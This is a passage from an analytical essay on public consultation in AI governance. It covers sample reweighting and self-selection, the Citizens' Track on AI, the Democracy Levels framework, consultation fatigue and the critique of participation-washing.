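With typical participants, reweighting turns a false majority into the correct minority. It makes the estimate less precise, though, because a few older people now count for a lot. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

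1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The 1,000 participants therefore provide about as much precision as a random sample of 640.

When the participants are keen, reweighting hardly helps. The result is still 20 points too high because the older people who joined think differently from those who didn't. Recruiting a hundred thousand participants of the same kind would make the result look more certain, but it would be just as wrong. The developer could also weight by chatbot use if a good survey had measured it in the whole population, but can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured.

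Reweighting votes can't represent a group if none of its members took part, and it can't add arguments that nobody made. If only one shift worker joins a discussion, an analyst can count her vote five times afterwards, but the other participants will still have heard from only one shift worker. Organisers have to deal with this beforehand by inviting people at random, paying them and offering sessions at different times.

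### Current proposals

Proposals for public input into AI should therefore say who will be invited and on what terms. It is also fair to ask whether the proposals would bind decision-makers, pay participants, limit requests to them and report back to them.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring public discussions into international decisions about AI. Its main target so far has been the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points" where leaders would hear and consider the results of public deliberation.

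The campaign does best on reporting back. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) proposes tracking how public input shapes the Dialogue and telling participants what happened, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the input. It encourages funders to support organisations that can reach people without internet access, but doesn't propose paying the participants themselves or limiting how often people are asked.

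Davies also says that people around the world want to be included in debate about AI. But the survey figures in the response, such as the 70 percent of people across 42 countries who think AI regulation is necessary, measure demand for regulation, not willingness to take part.

Some evidence suggests that people do take part. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) describes a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI in the last five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. But as with Recursive Public, the total doesn't show what share of the people invited took part.

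The campaign's simplest format is open to whoever attends, so self-selection will be a problem. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes these conversations, which last one and a half to three hours. They could be a good way to learn about local worries, but a summary of them shouldn't be presented as representing the public. The campaign also envisages longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies.

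Davies cites a project that avoided the problem of getting people to a meeting. Britain's Department for Education commissioned discussions about AI in schools, which teachers ran in their own classrooms. Over six weeks the project gathered views from more than 1,000 students, and it led to changes in government standards. The students were already at school, so their participation is weak evidence that they wanted to take part, but the project suggests that organisers could go to places where people already meet.

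The Democracy Levels framework from Ovadya and colleagues is a way to rate processes rather than a process itself. It describes how much power an organisation has handed over:

| Level | Role of the public process |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it in a way set out beforehand |
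| 3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Anthropic's public constitution exercise and Meta's forums are both at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post, reaches level 4 on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework assesses power and representativeness separately.

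The framework can show that a process isn't binding, but it can't force an organisation to make it binding. Its questionnaire, the Democratic System Card, covers whether people are willing and able to participate, whether they receive appropriate compensation, and whether outsiders can find out what was decided and why. The questions about participation don't cover how often the same people are asked to take part, which could matter at level 4 if every new model started another consultation.

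The French climate assembly shows why it matters whether a commitment is enforceable. Its members received pay, including compensation for lost earnings, and Ter-Minassian reports that the president promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for direct implementation. The promise did not bind the government, which weakened several key proposals, and most did not take effect in their original form.

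Limiting requests should be the easiest condition to meet. If ten developers each consulted a new random sample of 2,000 people four times a year, they would need 80,000 participants a year. If only 5 percent of those invited took part, the developers would have to send 1.6 million invitations a year. In a country with 200 million adults, the average adult would get one about every 125 years. Fatigue becomes a serious risk only if developers keep returning to the same panel or ask all their users every time.

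### Whether consultation gives companies unearned legitimacy

Critics fear that companies will consult the public just for show. Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss "participation-washing", in which talk of empowering people hides private gain. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, a 1969 model that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The middle rungs are tokenism, where officials consult people but give their views little weight.

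A review of 80 papers about participatory AI projects gives the critics some support. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, only 10 percent of the projects involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 5 percent let them reject AI as a solution. Most involved people in work on the user interface. A company could consult thousands of people about a chatbot's tone without asking whether a school or hospital should use it.

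A company can benefit from any turnout, presenting a high one as public approval of its rules and a low one as a lack of public interest. Facebook cited low turnout when it overruled the majority of its voters in 2012. The company also chooses the question, so it can avoid subjects where it might dislike the answer.

Supporters reply that limited influence is better than none. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, argues that public deliberation can reveal questions that company teams working in isolation miss. Siu helps run the Stanford laboratory that organises Meta's forums, so she has an interest in their reputation. But she also writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough", and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to deliberate with the public.

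Ovadya and colleagues argue that early exercises build the skills organisations need before they can safely share more power. A binding decision by a badly informed or unrepresentative group could do harm. They also think their levels can expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. If a company calls an advisory survey "democratic control", critics can point out that the survey is only at level 1.

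This is a reasonable defence of advisory processes that companies describe honestly. It doesn't justify repeating them indefinitely, because a company that has learned how to consult people can no longer say it isn't ready to share power. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment on speaking to a selfish decision-maker suggests that pretending to listen may also be risky for the company.

A developer could answer much of the criticism by committing itself before it knows the result. For example, it might promise to adopt an assembly's proposed default for political questions within six months unless the proposal breaks the law or fails a published safety test. That would be level 2. The nurse wouldn't have to attend anything, and if the default hadn't changed after six months, she could look up which of the two reasons the company had given.
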